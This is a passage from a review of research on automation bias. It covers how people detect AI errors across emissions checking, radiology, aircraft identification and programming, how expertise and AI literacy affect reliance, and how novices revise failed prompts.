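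Workers' attitudes towards AI mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had completed a survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate, even after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as how comfortable they were with tables.

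The results also varied greatly with the type of mistake. Workers caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although those rules appeared on every screen. In one table the AI's figure was correct, but only 21% of workers accepted it. Recognising that it was correct required knowing that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity.

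These are among the most direct measurements of detection rates in this kind of research, and they suggest that a person's rate depends on the type of error. The same workers caught most of the errors they could find by comparing two numbers but missed most of those that required some knowledge of the subject. The chatbot's mistake about the home office is of the harder type, because nothing on the screen contradicts it.

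### What people do after they see errors

The first three figures surprisingly made no difference in Beck's experiment. Three mistakes in a row ought to make people more suspicious, and Lee's operators did lose trust after a fault. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers may already have held firm beliefs about AI, or that they judged each table on its own. Many workers may also have missed the mistakes and so had no reason to lose trust.

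People do respond to errors when the errors are obvious. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants guessed each outcome before seeing it, and afterwards got a summary of how often the tool had failed.

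They then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a prize of 50 cents for each diagram it drew correctly. The computer set a random price, and anyone who bid at least that much paid the price and took part. Under this rule, it makes sense to bid exactly what the chance seems worth, so the bids measure how willing people are to rely on the tool.

People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21. Bids did not differ significantly between people who had seen failures on simple diagrams (23 cents) and those who had seen failures on complex ones (25 cents). Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, because they make an AI seem unpredictable. An exploratory analysis did find this effect among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI and had seen five errors. The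 researchers found it only after looking at several subgroups, but if it holds up, people who know little about AI may draw broader conclusions from a mistake on a simple task.

Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and who didn't mind risk, would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on the group. The real bids were lower in every group and fell by only six cents across the groups instead of 20, so people undervalued the tool most when it performed best. This may be partly because they had to write the prompts themselves and doubted that they could. The result doesn't look like automation bias. People who have just watched an AI fail can be too wary of it, whereas the workers checking emissions figures accepted many errors that nobody had pointed out.

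### Weaker effects in medical practice

Other evidence comes from doctors who used AI in their normal work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot, which asked about their symptoms and wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The specialist read this report just before the consultation. For the other patients, the report gave only their age and sex.

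To look for signs that the specialists had simply copied the chatbot, Tao and colleagues tested whether a classification program could distinguish notes on patients who had used it from notes on patients who had not. The program did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences when they compared history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment separately. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's content directly.

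The evidence is weaker than that, because nobody planted errors. When a chatbot is right, a doctor who copies its diagnosis will write much the same note as one who reaches it independently. The chatbot's reports and the doctors' notes agreed on 66.7% of diagnoses, and in most of the remaining cases the doctor had left the note blank. Open disagreement was rare, at 2.8% to 5.7% across history-taking, diagnosis and tests. Copying could therefore have been common but hard to detect. The specialists did use the reports. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot alone, and of the 72 specialists who found it useful for their decisions, 63 valued its preliminary diagnoses. The trial makes it less likely that the chatbot changed doctors' decisions wholesale, but it can't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

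*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) comes closer to an answer, because its researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used the AI's own mistakes. In a randomised trial, pathologists worked both with and without the AI. Its prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations (2.3%). In 12 of those 120, the pathologist adopted the wrong prediction and did worse as a result. That is only 0.2% of all assisted observations, but 10% of those where the AI was wrong. The pathologists showed some automation bias, but it did little harm, mainly because the AI was rarely wrong.

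### Error rates, stakes and the missing follow-up

Researchers usually plant many errors, because studying an error rate of 2% would take thousands of answers. In the physician trial, half of the recommendations given to the flawed-advice group contained deliberate mistakes. In Beck's experiment, four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so a worker who rejected every figure without checking would have scored 57%, not far below the actual average.

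A high error rate also gives sceptical people an advantage. Suppose, hypothetically, that a sceptic catches 75% of wrong answers but rejects 35% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 25%. When four answers in seven are wrong, the sceptic judges 71% of all answers correctly and the enthusiast 66%. When only 5% are wrong, the sceptic judges 66% correctly and the enthusiast 74%. With these made-up rates, the sceptic is more accurate only if more than 40% of answers are wrong. Beck's sceptics also rejected more right answers, so their advantage might disappear with a better AI. They would still miss fewer errors, and might be the better choice where missing an error does much more damage than rejecting a right answer.

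It is less clear how a high error rate affects automation bias itself. If people notice the errors, they may become more careful than they would be in ordinary use, and the experiment will understate the problem. If they don't notice, the experiment will record far more harm than a reliable model would cause the same people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns that the results of a radiology experiment in which 12 of 40 simulated suggestions were wrong should not be applied directly to practice.

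Low stakes are another limitation. The online participants stood to win or lose a few cents per answer, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Small payments reduced reliance on AI in the film experiments but not in the emissions experiment, so the effect of larger payments is unclear. Doctors may care more about getting a case right, but most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have also used written cases or structured tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. In a real clinic, a patient can mention a new symptom that exposes a bad suggestion, but a busy doctor has less time to look for errors.

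These experiments mostly stop at the first answer, which is their biggest gap for understanding how novices refine prompts. The emissions workers could reject a figure or replace it themselves, but they couldn't ask the AI to look again. People in the film experiments could request an answer but couldn't question it. Anthis and colleagues had participants write prompts, but showed them the results only at the end of the study to prevent them from learning along the way. The experiments therefore measure whether people accept an answer, and some measure how often they detect a flaw, but none provides a repair rate.

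Letting people ask follow-up questions could also change whether they accept the AI's advice. Someone with a vague doubt about the turtle might ask the model to explain its answer, get a different colour and decide not to answer. But the model might instead give confident reasons for the first colour, leading her to drop a justified doubt.

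## Experiments that compare novices with experienced people

Experts usually get more answers right than novices, whatever the AI tells them, so to find out whether experience protects people from bad advice, researchers have to compare how far each group's accuracy falls when the advice is wrong. If it falls from 90% to 80% for experts and from 70% to 40% for novices, the drop is three times as large for novices.

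### Domain expertise

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists with different levels of experience rate mammograms with the help of computer suggestions. The researchers simulated the suggestions, without generative AI, and made 12 of the 40 in the test wrong. With correct suggestions, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time and very experienced ones 82.3%. With wrong suggestions, the figures were 19.8% and 45.5%. Experience made almost no difference except when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong.

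Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a similar test with advice from a language model. They had ChatGPT-4 Turbo write 15 fictional cases, each with a patient's history and a description of the scans. Two breast radiologists checked the cases and agreed on the right answers. The participants were 20 radiology residents, who are doctors still in training. Ten were at an early stage, and ten were more advanced and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

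Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a line interpreting it. The researchers prepared two versions of each case, one with a sound estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from that. Each resident saw only one version of a case, chosen at random. The table shows how often residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy, alongside the ratings from Dratsch's experiment.

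| Study | Group | Right, with correct advice | Right, with wrong advice | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1 |

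The residents also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced residents gave sound estimates a median rating of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1, so they could tell the two apart very well. Early-stage residents' median ratings were 4 and 3. They seem to have had some doubts about the wrong estimates, but often too little doubt to reject them.

The researchers summarise the difference as an odds ratio of 0.09, meaning that an advanced resident's odds of adopting a wrong suggestion were 9% of an early-stage resident's. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the early-stage resident had a 50% chance of adopting the suggestion, the advanced resident would have a chance of about 8%. The estimate is imprecise because each group had only ten people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to about 0.3, which in this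 example would put the advanced resident's chance between 3% and 23%.

Lack of knowledge explains some of this difference. Nobody in the study worked without AI, so the researchers counted residents as biased whenever their answer matched the wrong suggestion, even if they would have given the same answer alone. Even when the AI's estimate was sound, early-stage residents put only 57.3% of cases in the right diagnostic category, compared with 88% for advanced residents.

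Surprisingly, the trainees resisted wrong advice much better than the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study. The most likely reason is that the trainees read written descriptions, while the radiologists had to find and interpret the abnormality in an image. An advanced trainee who reads a description of a suspicious lump can largely tell from it that a low risk estimate must be wrong. Expertise seems to help most when people can recognise the error from the material they are given.

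Chatbot users also work mostly with text, but they often write it themselves. The two breast radiologists made sure that each case contained the facts a resident needed. The employee with the home office left out her employment status when she described her own case, so an expert reading her conversation would have had to notice a missing fact as well as a wrong answer.

### Relying less, and learning more

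Experience can also affect how far people move towards the AI's answer. Researchers often measure this with the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If a pathologist first estimates that 30% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 35%, the weight is 5/20, or 0.25. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice. They also cite a study in which general practitioners moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimates of cancer risk.

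The lower reliance found among more experienced pathologists fits an older theory that people with little experience of a task over-rely on automation. But a measure of reliance counts moves towards both correct and wrong predictions, so pathologists who relied on the AI less may have avoided some mistakes and missed some improvements. Only measures that separate good advice from bad, such as the rate of negative consultations, can show whether experienced people rely on AI more wisely.

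*When AI performs, what remains?* describes patent lawyers whose later gains without AI went mainly to the seniors. This raises a different possibility, that experts learn more from AI. Perhaps the seniors could see why an AI draft was better than their own and reuse the idea, while the juniors got a better draft without seeing why it was better. The review doesn't establish this explanation, but if it is right, the same could happen with prompting. A beginner whose second prompt happens to produce a good answer would learn little from it unless she could see what improved.

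The review also describes an evaluation of AI agents in which trust grew more among less skilled workers after they used the agents. The review suggests that trust may grow fastest where people are worst at judging when to trust. However, the least skilled quarter of workers did better than the agent alone in only 27% of comparisons, while the most skilled quarter did so in 74%. Less skilled workers therefore had more reason to trust the agent, and their growing trust may have been partly justified.

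### Knowing a little about AI

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn proposed that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to over-rely on it, because they think they understand it. They suggested that people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, while those who know a lot are aware of its limits. The theory resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overrate their knowledge of it.

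*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each one belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers also scored each person's AI background using a short quiz, how much they had heard about AI, and their experience with programming and AI applications.

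According to the researchers' model, people with the lowest AI background switched their answers after 20% of AI recommendations. The figure peaked at 25% as background rose and fell to 16% at the top of the scale. The model expresses this as a curve. If *x* is the background score, from 0 to 1, the logarithm of the odds of switching changes by:

1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

The curve rises until *x* is about 0.42 and then falls. The reported 16% matches its value at *x* = 1, but nobody scored above 0.9, where the formula gives about 19%. So the people who knew most about AI probably switched about as often as those who knew least. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so the sample also had few real experts.

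Switching is also a poor measure of automation bias, because people were sometimes right to switch. A closer measure is the share of switches that corrected a mistake instead of introducing one. Among people who had done badly in practice, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. The rise supports the idea that knowing more about AI helps, but it looks more like steady improvement than a higher risk for people with a moderate AI background.

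Another problem is that participants did little better than chance in practice, getting an average of 2.65 of the five aircraft right when guessing would have scored 2.5. Many were probably still guessing in the main rounds, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a system described as having "undergone extensive testing and training". Participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had made half of its recommendations wrong. The curve may therefore reflect whom people turn to when they don't know the answer more than how carefully they check.

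### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. On the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

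Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers also fitted a model to the trials with wrong AI advice and estimated the difference in log odds between cadets and the public as −0.937. A cadet's odds of following wrong advice were therefore about 39% (*e* to the power of −0.937) of those of a similar member of the public. The model's predicted probabilities, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, give nearly the same odds ratio. Based on the standard error of 0.371, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.19 to 0.81, so the cadets' advantage could be large or fairly small.

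Cadets knew more about AI, with an average background score of 0.41 compared with 0.25, but AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the statistical model controlled for group. However, the model was linear, so it could not detect a peak at intermediate levels of AI background.

The cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. Their resistance is more impressive because they had more correct answers for wrong advice to overturn. If both groups did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong advice overturned roughly 10% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's. But the cadets' skill may also explain their resistance, since people who can see the answer for themselves have less reason to take advice.

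Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had completed its testing (8.5%) as when told that testing was still under way (4.6%), while the public switched at about the same rate in both cases. Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but this couldn't have improved their answers, because the researchers chose at random which recommendations were correct, regardless of the testing label.

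The researchers also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. This figure seems to include trials where people had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice. Only about half of the recommendations were correct, and the cadets can't have started out wrong on nearly all of those. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the cadets were too sceptical of good advice.

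### Programmers who can explain the error

A study of programmers is closer to prompting, because the participants tried to explain why the AI had failed. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, by Dirk Leffrang and colleagues, sets out the plan for the experiment. The information systems journal BISE accepted the plan in January 2025, according to its *Registered Reports*. Journals review the methods of a registered report before the researchers collect any data, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient result or change the hypothesis afterwards.

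Under the plan, programmers would write Python code for three tasks. After each attempt, they would see code from GitHub Copilot, an AI programming tool, and could revise their own. They would then learn what share of the tests each version passed. On the second task, one group would get bad code from Copilot, which had no access to the data file and so produced plausible names for columns that didn't exist. The researchers expected programmers with more AI literacy to take less of this bad advice and to be more willing to accept good advice on the next task.

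OwnYourAI's *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, a consultancy's summary of the finished study, reports results for 542 US programmers. Those who received bad code took 5.6% less advice on that task and 9.4% less on the next one, where the code was good. Programmers also took 3.5% less advice for each standard deviation increase in AI literacy, roughly the gap between an average programmer and one who scores higher than 84% of the others. This reduction was greater when the advice was bad, so AI literacy was associated with better judgement, but also with some general wariness. The effect was small.

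How the programmers explained the bad code matters more for prompt refinement. One with higher AI literacy wrote, "I think the AI didn't know the variable names". Those with lower AI literacy were more likely to blame the AI, citing for example its "poor habits in learning". Psychologists call this correspondence bias, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character and overlook the situation. A programmer who thinks the AI lacked the variable names knows to put them in the next prompt, while one who thinks the AI is a bad programmer has little reason to write another.

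This is some of the best evidence that AI literacy could raise the repair rate as well as the detection rate. It is indirect, because the programmers revised their own code and never sent Copilot a follow-up prompt.

Other studies of AI literacy differ on whether it makes people rely on AI more or less. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* cites an experiment in which people who read about AI delegated 14.1 percentage points more work to it. It also cites a study of clinicians in which those unfamiliar with AI were seven times as likely to match their treatment decisions to its recommendations. These results are compatible if people who understand AI use it more when it is good and less when it is bad. In the first experiment, the AI generally improved people's performance, so delegating more was a good decision.

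There is less evidence that practice with chatbots helps than that AI literacy does. Horowitz and Kahn measured AI experience in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, largely by asking about programming and about applications that use AI. In the experiment on AI alignment, heavy users were no better than others at predicting a model's choices. Prior experience also did not predict success among some groups of students. Regular use may still make people better at prompting, but these experiments provide little evidence that it does.

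### When skilled people do worse

Sometimes an aid makes the most skilled people perform worse. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without cancer-detection software. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software, according to *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026).

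One possible explanation is omission error. A skilled reader working alone might search an image until she finds a faint sign of cancer, but with software that marks suspicious areas, she may assume an unmarked image is clear. A less skilled reader would probably have missed that cancer anyway, so relying on the software would hurt her accuracy less. But the result comes from only six people, and some may have seemed more skilled than they were because they were lucky with the cases they read.

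Experienced people can also lose skill. *When AI performs, what remains?* describes a study of doctors who began to use AI routinely to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before the change and 22.4% afterward. The study only compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the decline. But if AI caused it, people need to keep working without AI to retain some of the expertise that lets them catch its mistakes.

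### Resisting advice and noticing its influence

Requarth distinguishes between rejecting a bad suggestion and noticing that AI has changed how you see a problem. A neuroscientist who asks a chatbot to comment on a grant proposal may spot every scientific error in its reply. But if the chatbot criticises the budget, its criticism may lead her to spend the afternoon on the budget, even if she rejects every change it suggests.

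The clearest evidence that experts can miss this kind of influence comes from a study without AI. Researchers altered the prices on property listings and asked estate agents and undergraduates to value the properties. The agents had an average of seven to nine years of experience, yet the listed price shifted their valuations as much as the students', an effect psychologists call anchoring. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the agents denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

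The experiment measured influence and awareness separately. The difference between valuations at high and low listed prices shows how much the price influenced people, and their own accounts show how much of that influence they noticed. A listed price normally contains some information about what a property is worth, so it isn't foolish for agents to take it into account. It is harder to defend the German legal professionals in Requarth's other example, who rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence and then chose one closer to the number they had rolled.

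People can also fail to notice AI's influence on them. Requarth describes an experiment in which participants wrote essays on topics such as the death penalty while an AI offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the views the suggestions favoured, but most didn't notice and called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. This makes interviews and surveys weak evidence about automation bias, even when the people answering are experts. For example, a lawyer who says she always checks a chatbot's answers may be describing what she intends to do, not what she does.

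Knowledge of AI may even make people worse at judging their own work with it. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues had people use ChatGPT to answer questions from the Law School Admission Test. Participants with higher AI literacy were more confident about how well they had done, but judged it less accurately. Requarth concludes that knowledge of AI "degraded" their self-assessment, but the study can't establish that because the researchers didn't assign anyone's level of literacy. People who think highly of their own abilities may learn more about AI and also overestimate their test scores.

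*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found a similar gap between confidence and quality. People who relied more on a generative AI's advice were more confident in the AI and in themselves afterwards. Their answers were more detailed, probably because the AI's were long, but they did not check the output thoroughly and missed key information.

These results are consistent with the study of programmers, in which those with higher AI literacy took less bad advice. A person can be good at rejecting wrong answers and still overestimate how many she has caught. When she refines prompts, recognizing a wrong answer helps her see that she needs another prompt, but if she overrates her results, she will be satisfied and stop too soon.

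### Why experience may not be the cause

In most of these experiments, researchers randomly assigned who saw wrong advice, but they couldn't randomly assign experience. The results can therefore show that wrong advice harmed the early-stage residents, but not that another two years of training would have prevented it. The advanced residents may have differed from the start, for example because some weaker trainees had left or because a hospital had attracted better applicants in earlier years.

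The cadets and the public differ in many such ways. West Point selects its students, and only 45% of the cadets the researchers contacted completed the survey. All of them attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also took part three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI mistakes a common topic of conversation. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap doesn't matter much, because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. They are right about the task, but people's willingness to trust an AI may well have changed in that time.

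Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, as Kahn and colleagues did for age, sex, attitudes to AI and practice scores. But a score from five practice rounds is a rough measure of ability. Two people who both got four right may differ considerably, so adjusting for the score removes only part of the difference in ability between the groups. Researchers also cannot adjust for characteristics they did not measure, such as patience or willingness to disagree.

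Even if experience is the cause, it is unclear which part of it matters. Ten years in a profession bring knowledge, but also confidence, seniority and practice in defending decisions. If knowledge protects people from automation bias, beginners need to learn the subject. If confidence does, encouraging them to disagree with the AI might be enough, though without the knowledge they would also reject more of its correct answers.

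In a stronger test, researchers would teach the subject to a randomly chosen half of a group of novices, then give everyone the same mixture of good and bad answers and let them send follow-up prompts. This is practical for a course that lasts a few weeks, but researchers can't randomly assign people to work as radiologists for ten years. The best available evidence on long experience would come from following the same trainees for several years and testing them repeatedly with new cases.

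## Observation of novices as they write and revise prompts

Most experiments on wrong AI advice end when a person accepts or rejects an answer, so researchers have to watch novices work to find out what they do next. Many ask people to think aloud, or say what they are thinking, while software records the screen. Some add an eye tracker, which records where a person looks and for how long. Others collect the prompts afterwards and code them, sorting each prompt or change into a category such as "adds information" or "changes only the wording".

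All of these records have gaps. People find it hard to talk while they concentrate, and talking may change how they work. An eye tracker can show that a student looked at a line of code for ten seconds, but she may have been reading it carefully or may simply have been stuck. Coding depends on the coder's judgement, so two researchers often code the same material separately and report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

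*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders agree on 90% of prompts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. That is good, but it only means that the coders applied the categories in the same way. The categories could still have little to do with what makes a prompt work.

### Ten people and a cooking chatbot

*Why Johnny Can’t Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of this kind. Ten people without expertise in AI tried to improve a chatbot that talks a cook through a recipe. They changed its behaviour by rewriting its instructions in English. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT.

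The novices worked opportunistically. When the chatbot did something wrong, they changed the instructions, tried again and moved on if the next reply looked better. Their design tool let them test prompts systematically, but they avoided doing so. They also over-generalised, taking one good reply as proof that an instruction worked and one bad reply as proof that the chatbot could not do what they wanted. They had these problems partly because they expected the chatbot to respond to instructions as a person would.

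Because a model's answers vary, a single reply can easily mislead. Suppose one prompt works 70% of the time and another works 40% of the time. Someone who tries each once has only a 42% chance of seeing the better prompt work and the other fail. There is a 46% chance that both work or both fail, and a 12% chance that only the worse prompt works.

Newer models have removed some of these difficulties. They follow plain instructions much more reliably than GPT-3 did, and MIT Sloan reports that people without technical backgrounds made good use of a newer model in one study. But *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting research, notes that the same prompt can still produce different answers and that a slight rephrasing can change the output. People can still draw firm conclusions from one reply, though this does less harm with a better model, because picking the worse of two prompts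 matters less when they work 95% and 90% of the time.

### Revising when a computer finds the errors

A beginner who accepts a wrong answer doesn't write a follow-up, so an observer can't see how she would have revised her prompt. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) therefore had software check the answers. Their 120 students, from three US institutions, had completed an introductory programming course but no later one, so they were close to novices in programming. Each student got eight exercises at the level of that course.

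For each exercise, students saw a few examples of what a short program should produce and described the program in English. The researchers didn't provide a written description because students might have copied it, as many children had in an earlier study. OpenAI's Codex model wrote code from the student's description, and the software ran the code and marked the examples that the code got wrong. Students could edit their prompt and try again or move on, and half of the exercises had a five-minute limit.

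In the simple model of detection and repair, a user who notices every flaw and never gives up ends with no flawed results. The software raised every student's detection rate to 100%, but the students solved only 57% of the exercises. Some tried very hard, including one who succeeded on the 32nd attempt and another who gave up after 26.

The paper's figures also allow a rough estimate of the repair rate, which the planted-error experiments could not provide. They imply about 2,550 prompts for 960 exercises, so about 1,590 prompts were follow-ups. Of these, 282 produced working code, a repair rate of about 18%, compared with 50% for the invented novice in the simple model. The estimate is harsh because it counts a prompt that fixed one of two errors as a failure and gives the most weight to the exercises students found hardest, where they sent the most follow-ups.

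Codex's inconsistent output made prompts harder to revise. Students resubmitted an unchanged prompt in 107 cases, and in 86 of them the model wrote a meaningfully different program. One student, referring to the cartoon cow that represented the model, said "I'm trying to change what I give to the cow" and wondered why its answer changed when the prompt had not. But in 70 of the 340 exercises that students abandoned, they edited a prompt and got the same wrong code back.

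Many students also misunderstood how the model worked. In interviews, 46 said that it looked for keywords, and some imagined it retrieving code from a kind of dictionary. Only 19 compared it to ChatGPT or a similar system, and they were slightly more successful. A student who thinks the model looks for keywords will respond to a failed prompt by searching for the right technical term, even if the prompt is missing information. Practice also did not help much in the short run, since students who did an exercise last did no better than those who did it first. The session lasted about 75 minutes, so students may still improve with more time.

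Outside this experiment, the students would also have had to find the errors. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied that step with 32 beginning programmers and concluded that understanding AI-written code is itself a barrier.

### Missing content or poor wording?

Some of Nguyen's students thought they failed because they had forgotten the proper terminology. A model can misinterpret a prompt's wording, but a prompt can also fail because it leaves out something the model needs, as the home-office question did. Deciding what to include is part of crossing the gulf of envisioning.

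Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, tried to separate the two causes using 1,749 prompts by 80 students, collected with the same kind of exercises and the same model. To test wording, they replaced technical terms in the prompts with terms students commonly used, such as "whole number" for "integer". They then ran the original and changed prompts on two newer models, with 200 attempts per prompt to average out randomness.

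Replacing nonstandard terms with standard ones did not reliably improve results, but some changes in the other direction made them worse. The success rate fell when a prompt called a list a "set", which means something different in Python, or asked the program to "print" a result that it should return. Most effects were small, which suggests that prompts with odd terminology usually fail for some other reason. The experiment changed only single terms, so it can't rule out problems with muddled sentences or a confusing order.

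To study the content of the prompts, experienced teachers listed the "clues" for each exercise, the facts about the program that a prompt should contain. They then compared each prompt with the student's previous one and recorded whether the student had added a clue, deleted one, changed a clue's level of detail or made only a trivial edit.

In one exercise, students had to prompt a model to write a program that calculates a shopping bill with sales tax. In the first example, a customer buys six cartons of eggs at 0.99, one carton of milk at 1.49 and two loaves of bread at 3.50, with tax at 7%. The correct answer is 15.44. In the first prompt, one student told the model to multiply the second and third items in each entry, add the results and multiply the total by "the sales tax plus 1". This is the right calculation, but it gives 15.4401, so the code failed the test.

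The student saw the failure and realised that the prompt needed to mention rounding. The second prompt repeated the first word for word and added an instruction to shorten longer results to two decimal places. The new code passed every test. The wording of the first prompt was fine, and the student's informal "shorten" worked as well as "round" would have. The follow-up succeeded because the student could tell from the difference between 15.4401 and 15.44 which one fact was missing.

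### Cycles of unproductive edits

Another student, S23, had more trouble with the same bill. Their first prompt included most of the clues but left out rounding. The second was only trivially different. The third added detail about the structure of the shopping list, which the student had already described well, and the code failed in a way they had already seen. The fourth added a missing clue other than rounding, and the student then gave up. Many other students reached the same point and succeeded once they mentioned rounding.

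Lucchetti and colleagues call it a cycle when a student's edits lead back to an earlier wrong result. They looked for cycles in 303 sequences of prompts.

| Sequence of prompts | Share that ended in working code |
|---|---|
| Final prompt contained every clue | 86% |
| Final prompt lacked at least one clue | 40% |
| Student never entered a cycle | 72% |
| Student entered a cycle | 30% |
| Student entered a cycle of more than three steps | 14% |

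About 90% of the edits in cycles involved missing clues, yet three-quarters only rewrote what was already there. Of the 44 sequences that escaped a cycle, 20 did so after the student added detail to an existing clue and 13 after the student added a new clue. Only seven escaped through a trivial edit, and some of those may have been luck, since the model's answers varied.

The paper's introduction overstates the result by claiming that prompts with missing clues "almost always fail", when 40% of them succeeded. In some of those cases, the program's name revealed the missing fact or the student had typed in the expected answers. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the teachers chose the clues partly by looking at what successful prompts tended to contain. The researchers tested the effect of wording by changing it, but they did not test content by adding the missing clue to failing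 prompts and running them again. Without that test, they cannot rule out that stronger students both included more clues and did other things better, or that harder exercises caused both the cycles and the failures.

Even so, the evidence favours missing content as the main problem. The bill example shows how missing content leads to failure, and the wording experiment makes the main alternative explanation less likely. It is less clear how often current models would fail on these prompts, because the two newer models, which still did poorly on them, date from 2024. A good model might now round an amount of money without being told to, and a student could paste in the examples instead of describing them. Neither would help with the tax question, because only the employee could supply her job status.

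### Finishing a program without understanding it

In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) gave 21 students in an introductory course 35 minutes to write a program that decides whether a user has entered more positive or more negative numbers. The students were free to use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types. They thought aloud while an eye tracker followed their gaze, and answered questions afterwards. Their teacher had used both tools in class from the first day and often discussed the tools' mistakes.

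All but one student finished. Ten of them, including the one who didn't finish, had what the researchers call metacognitive difficulties, such as solving the wrong problem or refusing to abandon a solution that could not work. They took an average of 23 minutes, compared with 12 for the others. They also accepted more of Copilot's suggestions, 33% compared with 25%, going by the figures for individual students. (The paper's own averages are 34.1% and 24.5%, apparently because they count one struggling student in the wrong group.)

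One of the ten said that they used ChatGPT "more like a personal tutor than an answer solver". Their first prompt asked for instructions, "but not the full answer", on how to keep track of whether numbers are positive or negative. ChatGPT gave six steps followed by a complete program. The student read the first step, scrolled down and copied the program. The program counted the positive and negative numbers but did not report which were more common, a requirement the prompt had left out. The student asked the researcher "How does a loop stop?" while trying to fix it.

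The student's next prompt asked for code that would tell whether there were more positive numbers, more negative numbers or an equal number of each. The new program needed only a small change to the layout of its output, which ChatGPT also explained. The student refined the prompt well, noticing that the output was wrong and telling the model what was missing, but still did not understand basic parts of the program they submitted. They could find the error because the assignment showed what the output should look like, whereas most people who ask a chatbot for advice have no such example to compare its answer with.

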